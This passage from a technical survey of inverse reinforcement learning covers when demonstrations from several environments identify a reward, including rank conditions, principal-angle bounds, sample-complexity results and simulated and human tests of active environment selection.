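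Theorem 8 of Rolland and colleagues adds a safety margin. Let ε be a bound on the error of every estimated transition matrix, measured by the most that the error can stretch any vector (its spectral norm). Let σ be the second smallest singular value of the stacked matrix built from the estimates. The true matrices satisfy the rank condition if

σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂).

The theorem refers to an eigenvalue, but the proof uses singular values. By Weyl's inequality, changing a matrix moves each singular value by at most the spectral norm of the change. The right side is an upper limit on that norm, so if σ exceeds it, the true singular value cannot be zero.

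Theorem 9 bounds the number of samples. With N sampled transitions per action, spread evenly over the states, all the errors in one environment are at most about

|S| √(log(|S||A|/δ)/(2N))

with probability at least 1 − δ, plus a smaller term that shrinks as 1/N. The number of samples therefore grows as 1/ε², and also with the square of the number of states.

In the two-state world, the right side of the test is ε, and the learner passes whenever ε is below half the true second smallest singular value. At 95% confidence for each environment, Theorem 9 guarantees this with about 460 transitions per action for q = 0.5 and about 790,000 for q = 0.01. Failing the test does not show that the reward is unidentifiable, because the learner might pass with more samples. The test also does not account for errors in the policies, which Rolland and colleagues assume the learner knows exactly.

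### A reversed reward that fits both demonstrators

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an example showing how badly a learner can do with approximate policies even when the rank condition holds. An agent receives a reward of 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In the first environment, it lands in the bad state with probability 0.75 whatever action it takes. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except for one action in the bad state, where it is 0.25 + β.

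The rank condition holds for every positive β, but when β is small, it takes many demonstrations to rule out the opposite reward, −1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. This reward fits the first demonstrator exactly, because that agent's actions have no effect. With β = 0.01, it also nearly fits the second demonstrator, who chooses the unusual action 49.8% of the time, while an agent with the opposite reward would choose it 50.2% of the time. Distinguishing these frequencies takes about 50,000 choices in the bad state.

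Now put an agent in a third environment, where it can either stay in the bad state or move to the good state for ever. With the true reward, it moves with probability 0.79 at each step, and with the reversed reward, 0.04. The reversed reward costs it 4.81 of a possible discounted total of about 16.2, entropy bonus included. An agent with no preferences at all would lose only 0.18. (The paper's formula for the third environment names the wrong state, but this version gives the stated loss of 4.81.)

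The learner would have rejected the reversed reward immediately if it had known the exact policies. Because it has only demonstrations, it can only look for a reward under which both demonstrators are approximately optimal, and the reversed reward satisfies that condition here.

### Angles between ambiguity spaces

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank condition with principal angles, which generalize the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already used.

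Any two ambiguity spaces share the constants, so their first principal angle is always 0. The second, θ₂, is positive exactly when they share nothing else, that is, when the rank condition holds. Its size measures how close the spaces are to sharing another direction. In the slipping world, θ₂ is 15° for q = 0.5, 3.4° for q = 0.1 and 0.34° for q = 0.01.

Their main guarantee covers two demonstrators with the same discount factor. Suppose both are within ε̂ of optimal for the inferred reward. The learner can then optimize that reward under any transition law whatsoever and lose at most

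ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy penalty, the set of allowed rewards and how often the agent visits each state. (This σ is not a singular value.)

The proof first shows that if the first demonstrator is nearly optimal for the inferred reward, then the inferred reward is close to the true reward plus some element of the first ambiguity space. The inferred reward therefore lies in a thin strip around that space, shifted by the true reward. The second demonstrator gives another strip, at an angle θ₂ to the first. The two strips overlap in a diamond whose far corner is 1/sin(θ₂/2) times as far from the center as the edge of a strip, so the diamond gets longer as the angle gets smaller. The loss grows at most with the square of the reward error, so squaring the distance to the far corner gives the bound.

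The angle alone multiplies the error by 57 for q = 0.5 and by about 112,000 for q = 0.01. The constants η and σ matter even more. With the usual entropy bonus, the overall factor grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), because a soft-optimal agent may take bad actions extremely rarely. Using Tsallis-1/2 entropy instead keeps bad actions more common, so the factor grows only polynomially.

For more than two demonstrators, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the largest θ₂ among all pairs and note that the result may be loose. In the earlier example with three states in a cycle, θ₂ is 0 for every pair, so the result gives no guarantee, even though the three demonstrators together identify the reward.

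They also prove a result for one demonstrator and a nearby environment. In this case a small angle between the environments helps, because the loss in the new one is at most a constant times the larger of two terms, one proportional to ε̂ and the other to D² sin²(θ_max). Here θ_max is the largest principal angle between the two environments, and D is the largest distance between two allowed rewards. If nothing limits D, even a slight change of environment can still make a fitted reward useless, as Skalse and Abate warn.

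### From recorded runs to a transferable reward

To find a reward that fits all the demonstrators, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour minimize the sum of their losses. Their algorithm starts with any reward and repeats these steps:

1. In each environment, it finds a nearly optimal policy for the current reward and runs it.
2. It compares how often these runs and the demonstrator's runs visit each state and action.
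3. It lowers the reward where its own policies go too often and raises it where they go too rarely.

The output is the average of the rewards from all rounds. For K demonstrators, on the order of K/ε̂² recorded runs of each and K²/ε̂² rounds are enough to make every demonstrator ε̂-optimal under this average reward with high probability.

Together, the two theorems bound the number of runs needed for a reward that works everywhere, but the bound is too large to be practical. For the slipping world with q = 0.5 and a uniformly random starting state, it comes to more than 10¹⁷ runs of each demonstrator for a loss of at most 0.1, while the table above suggests that tens of thousands of choices would give a good estimate.

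Part of this gap comes from the dependence on the angle θ₂. The bound grows as 1/θ₂⁴ because ε̂ must shrink as θ₂² and the number of runs grows as 1/ε̂². In the table, the number of choices grows only as 1/θ₂².

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* removes this inefficiency for one environment, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the agent acts for a fixed number of steps. The reward error falls as 1/√n with n recorded runs. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic in that error, so the loss falls as 1/n, whereas earlier guarantees gave only 1/√n. The proof does not require the demonstrator to visit every state often, because it weights each error by how much it affects behavior and gives no weight to errors that have no effect. A lower bound matches the 1/n rate up to logarithmic factors when transitions are deterministic and some allowed reward fits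 the demonstrator exactly.

### Many environments and few demonstrations

Villin and colleagues extend the 1/n rate to a learner that chooses from a finite list of environments, again with a deadline and known features. For each environment, they calculate how strongly the optimal policy reacts to a small change in the reward in each direction. This sensitivity, the curvature of the optimal value, measures how much information a demonstration provides. No number of demonstrations in an environment helps in a direction where the sensitivity is zero.

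The learner first goes through all the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It needs this estimate to work out which environment is most informative, because the curvature depends on the true reward. After that, it always requests a demonstration in the environment that would add the most information relative to what it already has.

If the warm-up uses at most half of the demonstrations, the worst loss over the list is at most of order d* d_U/n, up to logarithmic factors. Here n is the total number of recorded runs, d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the listed environments reveal, and d* is a similar number that also accounts for noise in the runs. This bound does not depend directly on the length of the list. If the learner kept cycling through the environments and only one were informative, the bound would contain the number of environments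 in place of d_U. Choosing which environments to use therefore improves the bound when there are more environments than reward directions.

The list still affects the warm-up, whose guaranteed length is proportional to the number of environments and inversely proportional to the information about the least-informed direction. Nearly identical environments can therefore require a very long warm-up. The amount of information required grows with the fourth power of the number of decisions per run. The learner can't calculate the exact length because it depends on the unknown reward, but it can calculate a looser limit.

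The guarantee is weaker for environments outside the list, whereas the one based on principal angles covers every transition law.

### When the learner does not know the transitions

In the slipping world, a learner with enough observed choices to use the policies has more than enough transitions to estimate the dynamics. Estimating a slip probability of 0.01 to within 10% takes about 40,000 observed "stay" actions, while estimating the value difference takes 59 million choices per state.

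When two environments have similar dynamics, a small error in estimating them can substantially change the inferred reward. If "stay" slips with probability 0.50 in one environment and 0.51 in the other, the learner must measure a difference of 0.01 between two noisy frequencies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the error in an estimate of sin θ₂ is proportional to the larger of the errors in the two transition laws. Their algorithm does not need explicit transition probabilities, but it must try out policies in every environment.

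Hao and colleagues study a learner that has only recorded transitions from two environments and can't experiment in either. Inferring the reward from the first environment and then optimizing it in the second would carry any error in the first step directly into the second, so they solve the equations for both environments as one system. An error of size e in solving the first environment's equations then affects the result only at order e², though errors from the limited records of both environments remain. The records from the first environment must also cover the situations that the new policy will reach, and the main analysis assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly.

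*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for a single environment that account for errors in both the estimated policy and the estimated transitions. The intervals apply to quantities such as the value of an alternative policy, or the value the agent would obtain with fewer actions. The learner must know the discount factor and, for most of these quantities, fix the average reward in each state. The intervals measure only sampling error, so they do not account for mistakes in the fixed averages.

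Learning the transitions requires observing next states. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) studies the reverse of the reward problem, in which the learner tries to recover the transition law of a fixed environment from optimal actions. Even knowing which actions are optimal for every possible reward on states and actions does not determine the transition law if the learner never observes next states.

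For example, take two states, two actions and γ = 0.8. The table gives the probability that each action leads to state 1 in each of two environments.

| Environment | State 1, action a | State 1, action b | State 2, action a | State 2, action b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In the second environment, the choice of action changes these probabilities by a ninth more, but the difference in value between the states is a tenth smaller for every policy and reward. The two effects cancel exactly, so the same actions are optimal in both environments for every reward.

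Batra proves that two transition laws are indistinguishable in this sense exactly when the same invertible matrix converts the value functions of one into those of the other for every policy and reward. If all transition probabilities are positive and each state has m actions, 1/m of the free parameters in the transition law stay undetermined, which is half of them when there are two actions, as here.

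If the reward can also depend on the next state, the learner can test each outcome directly, and the optimal actions almost always determine the transition law. State-only rewards reveal less about it than state-action rewards. In the original problem, by contrast, allowing the reward to depend on the next state makes the reward harder to identify.

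## Simulated tests with environments fixed in advance

Researchers who simulate a demonstrator know its true reward, so they can check whether a learner has found it. In these tests, every demonstrator follows the soft-optimal formula, and the learner inverts the same formula with the correct λ and discount factors. The tests can reveal mistakes in a proof, failures in a numerical method, and whether a complicated environment meets the rank condition, but not whether people or firms choose in this way. The environments are small, with at most 400 states. In the tests by Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues, the learner receives the exact policies and transition laws, which a real learner would have to estimate.

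### A near-perfect fit with the wrong reward

Cao and colleagues drew a random reward and random transition probabilities for a world with 10 states and 5 actions, and set λ to 1. They computed the soft-optimal policy for γ = 0.95 and then searched for a reward and a value function that reproduce that policy. They ran the search from six random starts, taking 2,000 steps each time to reduce the squared error in the action probabilities.

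The learned policy's probabilities had errors on the order of 0.0001, but the learned reward was wrong. By the theorem about a single demonstrator, a ten-dimensional family of rewards fits this policy equally well, and which of them the search finds depends on its starting point.

The researchers then added the policy of a demonstrator with γ = 0.25 and searched for one reward that fits both policies. The searches now consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with reward errors about a tenth as large as before. Although the rewards were more accurate, they fit the policies less closely than in the first experiment, with policy errors on the order of 0.001.

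Two discount factors are enough here if the matrix of differences between the actions' transition probabilities has rank 9. Cao and colleagues did not check the rank, but it is 9 with probability 1 when the transitions for five actions are drawn at random. They attribute the remaining error to the search algorithm.

### Random worlds and noisy grids

Rolland and colleagues avoided the search by solving the linear equations for the two value functions. They first generated random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. The stacked matrix had rank 35 (2 × 18 − 1) for all 100 random seeds, so the two policies identified the reward up to a constant.

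The rank falls below 35 only if a set of polynomials in the transition probabilities all equal zero. So if one pair of environments passes the test, a pair drawn from a continuous distribution passes with probability 1, and the 100 seeds add little evidence beyond the first. Environments with more structure can still fail, because many of their transition probabilities are exactly zero or equal.

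The next test used a grid of 100 squares and four moves. The agent moved as intended with probability 1 − α and otherwise landed on a random neighboring square. The reward was a number for each square, minus a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. Two demonstrators with γ = 0.9 acted under noise levels α = 0.4 and α = 0.2. The rank condition held, and the learner recovered the reward up to a constant.

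A short calculation shows that this was not luck. Suppose w₁ and w₂ have the same shaping term in the two environments. The random part of the movement is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare two actions in the same square. Since all the squares are linked, 0.6w₁ − 0.8w₂ must be constant. Adding one constant to both functions makes it zero, so w₂ = 0.75w₁. Putting this back into the equation leaves

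w₁ = 0.9 Uw₁,

where U averages over the neighboring squares. The largest value of w₁ can't exceed 0.9 times itself, and the same argument applies to the smallest value, so w₁ is zero. The undetermined function was therefore constant from the start. The argument works for any two different noise levels below 1.

The learner also recovered the reward when the noise stayed fixed and the discount factors differed. In that case the theorem requires only that the squares be linked, which the border ensures. In a further run, the true reward depended only on the square, and the learner recovered it without being given this information.

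### Why gains stop after four demonstrators in the wind

Rolland and colleagues then added wind as an exogenous variable. Each state combines a square with one of four wind directions, which makes 400 states. At each step, the wind pushes the agent one extra square. The next wind direction is random, with probabilities that differ between demonstrators.

The ambiguity shrank with each demonstrator up to the fourth, but not with further ones. Some ambiguity always remained, as the theorem on exogenous variables predicts. Even so, under new wind probabilities, optimizing the reward inferred from four demonstrators gave the same policy as optimizing the true reward.

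They conjecture that the number four is related to the number of wind directions, and counting the free values confirms this. A potential on squares and wind directions has 400 values, all free with one demonstrator. Changing the wind's probabilities changes only the weights with which the agent averages over the next wind direction, not how it moves from a given square in a given wind. The shaping term therefore remains free with a second demonstrator only if the change in weights shifts the potential's average by the same amount in every square.

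That makes 99 conditions, so 301 free numbers remain. A third demonstrator leaves 202 and a fourth 103. A fifth adds no conditions, because four probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in only three independent ways, so the fifth set is a weighted combination of the first four. The prediction for a new wind succeeds because its probabilities are also a weighted combination of those four sets.

One of the 103 numbers is the constant, three describe rewards for the wind itself, and the other 99 come from ordinary potentials on the squares. No change in the wind can reveal these 99, so the new wind was a mild test. They could lead to wrong predictions if the noise in the agent's movements changed or a wall were added.

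Two demonstrators in the same wind with different discount factors leave 301 numbers in the reward undetermined, but the inferred reward also gave the right policy for a third discount factor. The undetermined part of the reward depends on the square and the wind, and its average over the wind directions is the same in every square. An agent chooses its next square before it knows what the wind there will be, so it can't steer toward the combinations of square and wind where this part is higher, whatever its discount factor. The theorem about commuting actions doesn't cover this grid.

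### A firm's investment decisions

The last environment is a standard investment model from corporate finance. The state is a firm's capital and productivity, each with 20 levels, and the action is one of 20 investment rates. Productivity evolves regardless of how much the firm invests. The two demonstrators differ only in the standard deviation of the random shocks to productivity, which is 0.02 for one and 0.04 for the other.

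Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 552, but identifying the reward up to a constant requires 799. This leaves 248 free numbers, counting the constant. The method used for the wind also explains this figure. Capital evolves the same way in both environments, so each independent difference between the two productivity matrices removes 19 of the original 400 free numbers. Getting from 400 to 248 means removing 152, which takes eight such differences. Even the maximum of 19 differences would leave 39 free numbers, so demonstrators who differ only in their productivity shocks can never identify an unrestricted reward in this model.

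The reward inferred from the first two environments nevertheless produced the correct policy in a third, where the standard deviation was 0.6. Adding this third environment raised the rank by exactly 400, as the theorem on generalization requires.

Next, the researchers restricted the learner to rewards that are weighted sums of three known quantities: sales, capital after depreciation, and investment. The true weights are 1, 1 and −1. The extended matrix has 803 columns and rank 803, so the theorem on features guarantees that the two policies determine the reward exactly, including the constant, and the learner did recover it.

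This result is more fragile than it looks, because other weights can produce the same behavior. Next year's capital is this year's capital after depreciation plus investment. If we use capital k as a potential, the shaping term k − γk′, where k′ is next year's capital, is therefore a weighted sum of the second and third features. Adding this term to the reward leaves both policies unchanged, because the two firms share a discount factor and accumulate capital in the same way. With γ = 0.9 and 10% depreciation, for example, the weights 1, 1.21 and −1.9 produce the same behavior as the true ones.

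Under the model's formulas, the rank should therefore be at most 802. The extra 1 most likely comes from the simulation rounding next year's capital to a grid of 20 levels. A learner with data from real firms could not rely on this rounding to find the price of investment. Two firms with different known discount factors would solve the problem, since the shaping term depends on γ.

### Tests with recorded runs

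Later simulations replaced exact policies with samples of behavior. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used a 6-by-6 grid where wind pushes the agent one extra square with probability β. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. They drew ten true rewards, each giving +1 or −1 to ten random combinations of state and action, and recorded between 1,000 and 1 million runs of 100 steps from each demonstrator.

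At β = 0.01 the two environments differ in about one move in a hundred, and at β = 1 in almost all moves. The inferred reward came closer to the true one with more runs and with stronger wind, which increases the principal angle between the two ambiguity spaces. When the angle was small, the result depended heavily on the algorithm's starting reward, as in the experiment with one policy by Cao and colleagues. Here the rewards that fit are not all exactly equivalent, but there is hardly enough data to distinguish them.

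The researchers also optimized each inferred reward in two new environments. One had a south wind, and the other had no wind but rotated the actions, so that "right" moved the agent down and "up" moved it right. The losses in both followed the same pattern as the errors in the reward.

Villin and colleagues compare inferring a reward with copying behavior. Each environment has 20 states and 5 actions. The learner gets 100 recorded runs of 100 steps, either all from one environment or from a set of ten that it cycles through. The researchers then tested each method in 1,000 new environments and recorded the largest loss. The table gives this loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 repetitions, for even and uneven sets. All pairs of environments in an even set are meant to be about equally different, while an uneven set has some environments that resemble one another and others that differ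 from the rest.

| Method | Even sets | Uneven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a reward from ten environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infer a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Learn one policy meant to work in all environments (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |

A reward inferred from one environment did worse in new environments than a copied policy, probably because behavior in one environment does not fully determine the reward. Using ten environments in an even set reduced the loss to about a sixth. In the uneven sets, cycling through ten environments was barely better than copying one demonstrator. When all ten environments revealed the same information, every method did about equally well on the environments in the set.

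Ranking the two kinds of sets by the principal angles between pairs of environments would have given the opposite order. The second principal angle, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use in their guarantee for two demonstrators, averaged about 2° in the even sets and 33° in the uneven ones. Villin and colleagues aimed for 45° in the even sets, but their search for suitable environments fell far short. Together, the ten environments in each even set still revealed most of what mattered, much as three demonstrators can identify a reward when no two of them can.

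## Simulated tests with environments selected for their information

Villin and colleagues cycled through ten environments, so each received ten of the 100 demonstrations, even if it revealed little that the others had not. A learner could avoid this waste by using earlier demonstrations to choose each environment. Bisection does this, but it requires complete freedom to design the transition law or the task reward. An experimenter who can only move the walls of a maze may have no environment that splits the remaining possibilities in half, and so needs a way to score the available environments. Some scoring rules favor the environment where the learner would learn most about the reward, and others favor the one where the learner's current estimate would do worst.

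### The volume of the rewards that still fit

Amin and Singh score environments by how much the learner would learn from them. They assume that the demonstrator is strictly optimal and that its reward depends only on the state, so each observed policy gives a set of linear inequalities. With upper and lower limits on every reward, the solutions form a polytope with one dimension per state. The rewards that fit all the observations lie in the intersection of these polytopes, and its volume measures the learner's uncertainty about the reward. If the learner has prior beliefs about the reward, the volume can be replaced by the prior probability of the rewards that still fit.

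Observations have diminishing returns. Suppose that seeing one policy in one maze would rule out 30 of 100 candidate rewards. If earlier observations have already eliminated 20 of those 30, seeing that policy rules out only 10 more. Because of these diminishing returns, the number of rewards ruled out is called a submodular function of the observations. With such a function, a greedy learner, which takes the best next step without planning ahead, can do almost as well as one that plans the whole sequence.

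The greedy learner scores each environment before it sees a policy there, so it uses the volume of rewards that the least informative policy would eliminate. Every policy is possible, because a reward of zero everywhere always fits and makes every policy optimal. The least informative policy is therefore the one consistent with the largest volume of remaining rewards. This rule steers the learner away from mazes in which most of the remaining rewards lead to the same behavior.

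Theorem 5 of Amin and Singh compares this greedy learner with the best possible strategy. Suppose the best strategy is guaranteed to eliminate some target volume with n environments. Submodularity implies that some environment always closes at least 1/n of the gap between the volume the greedy learner has eliminated and the target. After B rounds the gap has shrunk by a factor of at least exp(B/n), so n ln(V/ε) rounds are enough to come within ε of the target, where V is the initial volume. For ε equal to 1% of V, the greedy learner needs at most about 4.6 times as many environments as the best strategy.

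This guarantee is weak when there are many states. With 100 states, cutting 5% off the possible range of each reward removes 99.4% of the volume, so a learner can come within 1% of the target and still know almost nothing about the rewards. If n environments could narrow every range to a tenth of its width, they would leave 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume. To guarantee a volume of that order, the greedy learner needs 230n rounds instead of 4.6n. A small volume also doesn't rule out a large error, because a strip 10 units long and 0.001 wide has the same area as a square with sides of 0.1.

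### Choosing the walls of a maze

Amin and Singh tested the rule on 10-by-10 grids in which the learner chose where to put walls. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the other 94 had 0. The simulated agent had γ = 0.8, and after each choice of walls the learner saw the agent's entire optimal policy. There are too many possible mazes to compare them all, so in each round the learner drew ten at random and scored them using 1,000 reward functions sampled from those that still fit the policies seen so far.

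After each round, the learner also chose the single reward that maximized how much better the agent's actions looked than the alternatives, minus a penalty for large rewards. The error was the largest mistake in that reward on any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

With a single maze, the lowest error across 100 random mazes and ten penalty strengths was above 5, worse than guessing 5 for every square, which would give an error of exactly 5. After 25 rounds, the greedy learner's error was 0.27, while the better of two random schemes had an error of 0.97, which the greedy learner reached in only 16 rounds. Missing one of the squares worth 1 produces an error of 1, so random mazes mostly revealed the large reward but did not reliably reveal all the small ones. The random schemes also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical random mazes gave no new information.

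Some features of the setup helped every method. A strict optimizer's behavior does not reveal the scale of its reward, but the learner was given an upper limit of 10, which the true reward reached. The penalty favored rewards that are zero in most squares, as the true one was. When the researchers made the penalty too strong, the learner returned a reward of zero in every square.

Like bisection, the method cannot recover from a mistake by the agent. In a version where the learner saw only single runs, it could rule out the true reward even if the agent made no mistakes, because it filled in the unvisited squares with arbitrary actions and treated them as observed.

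### Looking for the environment where the estimate fails

Kleine Buening and colleagues instead ask where the learner would lose most by acting on its current beliefs. The learner has a probability for each candidate reward. In a given environment, the Bayesian regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for the true reward, averaged over the candidates. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the least regret is the one that is optimal for the average reward. Its regret is

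(average over candidates of the best value under each) − (best value under the average reward).

The learner requests a demonstration in the environment where this regret is largest, a rule called maximin Bayesian regret. For example, suppose the learner believes that one of two squares is worth 10 and the other 0, and that either is equally likely to be the valuable one. In a maze where the agent can go to only one of them, each choice has an average value of 5, while an agent that knew the reward would get 10, so the expected loss, or regret, is 5. If the agent can instead go to a third square known to be worth 12, the regret is zero, because going there is best whichever square is worth 10.

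Lemma 4.1 states that if this worst regret reaches zero, the average reward gives an optimal policy in every environment on the list. A policy's loss can't be negative, so if its average loss is zero, its loss is zero for every candidate reward with positive probability. This includes the true reward, as long as the learner's beliefs have not excluded it. The candidates may still differ, so the learner may not have identified the reward, but the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect behavior in any of the listed environments.

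The learner approaches the limit described by the lemma but never reaches it, because Kleine Buening and colleagues model a noisy demonstrator who has some chance of taking any action under any reward. Demonstrations can therefore make a candidate reward very unlikely but cannot rule it out.

### Combining demonstrations from several environments

ED-BIRL, the Bayesian version of the method, works in small environments. For each candidate reward, the learner multiplies together the probabilities of the recorded actions, each calculated in the environment where the agent took it. It then samples rewards in proportion to this product and uses the sample to calculate the regret. If the transitions in each state can be changed separately, the learner can build the environment with the largest regret state by state. Otherwise it has to compare candidate environments one at a time.

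For larger problems, the adversarial version, ED-AIRL, extends the method of Fu, Luo and Levine. That method trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from those of a simulated policy, while the policy learns to fool the classifier. With several environments, there is one policy and one classifier for each. The classifier for environment i contains the term

g(s) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s),

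where g is the reward and hᵢ is a potential. Every environment shares g but has its own hᵢ. Each hᵢ can absorb a shaping term that fits only its own environment, so the shared g has to explain what is left in all of them. This is a practical version of intersecting the ambiguity spaces, for rewards that depend only on the state.

ED-AIRL has no probabilities for its candidate rewards. As a rough substitute, it infers a reward from each environment separately, weights these rewards equally, and picks the environment where the jointly inferred reward does worst when measured against them. A reward inferred from one environment may be wrong because that environment leaves it ambiguous. Kleine Buening and colleagues also report that adversarial training was unstable, so a large disagreement can also be noise. The method also needs a lot of computation, because the number of policies it trains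 grows with the square of the number of rounds. Five rounds on a simulated robot took between half a day and a day on one machine.

### Three goals, lava and simulated robots

The first test used a maze with three goal squares worth 1 and strips of lava worth −1. The learner could place obstacles, and it saw two runs of a simulated agent in each maze. In a fixed maze the agent always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never discovered the other two. ED-BIRL put obstacles in the way of known goals, which made the agent go to another. After three mazes ED-BIRL had found all three goals and all the lava strips. In a second layout it found all the goals but only some of the lava, while a learner using random mazes had not found all three goals even after eight rounds. These results come from individual runs, not averages.

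Kleine Buening and colleagues also ran ED-BIRL on random problems with 50 states and measured the loss in 500 new environments. ED-BIRL did better than choosing environments at random after each of ten rounds.

The second test used ED-AIRL on a continuous maze and three simulated robots from MuJoCo. The researchers made 20 environments for demonstrations and ten others for testing by adding walls or changing gravity and the robots' bodies. Each method received 50 runs in total. Methods that used several environments spread these runs over five environments, or ten in the maze. The table shows average performance in the test environments, on a scale where 0 is a random policy's performance and 100 is the demonstrator's.

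| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-AIRL, environments chosen by regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| The same inference, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Adversarial IRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| One policy meant for all environments (RIME) | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 |
| Imitation with a classifier (GAIL) | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

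ED-AIRL did better than inference from a single environment in all four tasks. The evidence that choosing environments for their information helps is weaker. In the maze and Swimmer tasks, ED-AIRL's advantage over random choice is only slightly larger than its statistical uncertainty. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, random choice scored a little higher, so the gain came from having several environments. In the 20 demonstration environments, however, ED-AIRL beat random choice in three tasks and tied in the fourth.

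In the continuous maze, adversarial IRL barely improved with more runs from the same environment, while ED-AIRL improved until it had seen about 25 runs from five environments. ED-AIRL also consistently avoided selecting a maze in which the agent could not move.

The Swimmer scores above 100 show that the simulated demonstrators were not optimal on that task, since policies copied from the original robot did better in the test environments than the demonstrators trained there. The researchers trained each demonstrator with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for a fixed number of steps. The identification theorems require exactly optimal demonstrators, but the imperfections of these simulated ones are different in kind from a human's.

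### When the two criteria disagree

Suppose a learner can request only one demonstration. In environment X, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or go to a square that the learner believes is worth 20 with probability 0.05 and −2 otherwise. In environment Y, the alternative to staying is a square that is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. A demonstration in Y is certain to rule out half of the learner's beliefs, while one in X will probably rule out only 5%. The expected information gain is therefore 1 bit in Y and about 0.29 bits in X. Without a demonstration, however, the learner would stay where it is in X, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1, compared with 0.5 in Y. A learner that maximizes information about the reward would therefore choose Y, while one that minimizes expected loss would choose X.

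Kleine Buening and colleagues argue for the second choice because learning about rewards that never affect an optimal policy wastes demonstrations. They are right if the list contains every environment where the learner will use the reward. Otherwise, a reward that doesn't affect the optimal policy in any listed environment may matter later. Regret also measures only how much return a mistake would lose, not whether a demonstration would correct it.

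Measures of uncertainty can also fail by favoring states where demonstrations are uninformative. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier rule that requests demonstrations where the agent's actions are hardest to predict. They used a 6-by-6 grid with a "jail" that the agent could not leave. Every action in the jail has the same result, so a noisy agent chooses at random there. The rule requested every demonstration from the jail, and these gave no information about the reward.

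Bajgar and colleagues subtract the uncertainty about behavior that would remain if the learner knew the reward, which leaves the expected information gain. This gain is zero in the jail. Their method reduced uncertainty about the reward more than the alternatives did, although the learner chose only the agent's starting position. *AMBER* (Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, 2024) designs whole environments to maximize the entropy of behavior, and reports better reward learning. Maximizing entropy needs no correction if the demonstrator never acts at random, because the learner's uncertainty about the behavior then comes entirely from its uncertainty about the reward.

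The two aims can also be combined. After a warm-up, the rule of Villin and colleagues requests the most informative environment. Under this rule, the upper bound on the loss in an environment equals the information that environment still offers times a factor shared by all environments, so the most informative environment also has the highest bound on the loss.

They compared this rule with maximin regret in the random environments described in the previous section. Two of them, Villin and Dimitrakakis, had helped develop maximin regret. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations.

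| How the learner chose environments | Even sets | Uneven sets |
|---|---|---|
| In turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Largest regret | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Most information, after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Most information, from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

In the even sets, how environments were selected made little difference, and selecting by regret did slightly worse than taking turns. In the uneven sets, selecting by regret lowered the loss by 16%, and selecting by information lowered it by 36%. The information rule mostly chose environments whose rewards transferred well to the others, and the one that differed most from the rest.

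The proof of the guarantee requires the warm-up, but the simulation results were better without it. In the uneven sets, a warm-up that used a third of the demonstrations raised the worst loss on the list by about 15%. Villin and colleagues suggest that the information rule may choose varied environments from the beginning even without a warm-up.

In a further test with 100 mazes of 49 squares each, the information rule needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. The learner had to adapt its choices to earlier demonstrations to get this gain, since a version that picked all its mazes in advance did worse than taking them in turn.

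The rule often selected mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues count this kind of maze as a drawback of random selection because the mazes give no information. That is true if walls enclose the agent at its starting point, but if the agent can move, a soft-optimal demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. A learner that has not yet ruled out rewards in those squares would also have positive regret in such a maze, so the regret rule does not always avoid it.

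### Tests with people

All the demonstrators so far were programs that followed, or nearly followed, the model the learner assumed. Four studies tested related methods with people, but none had people act in environments that a learner had selected to reveal their rewards.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Its learner designs an environment and two robot paths through it, chosen to reveal as much as possible about the reward, and a person says which path is better. Twenty-five participants each answered six of these questions about a robot carrying coffee across a cluttered table and six about a delivery robot. For the table, the median correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.97, against 0.75 for random paths in random environments and 0.51 for a method that kept the environment fixed. For the delivery robot, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. All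 of these differences were statistically significant except the one between 0.97 and 0.75.

The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, instead of asking for their own preferences. The study therefore tests whether people can answer the questions consistently. It also shows that simulations can mislead. With simulated users, random paths in random environments were competitive in the delivery task, but with people they gave much worse results, and participants found them harder to compare.

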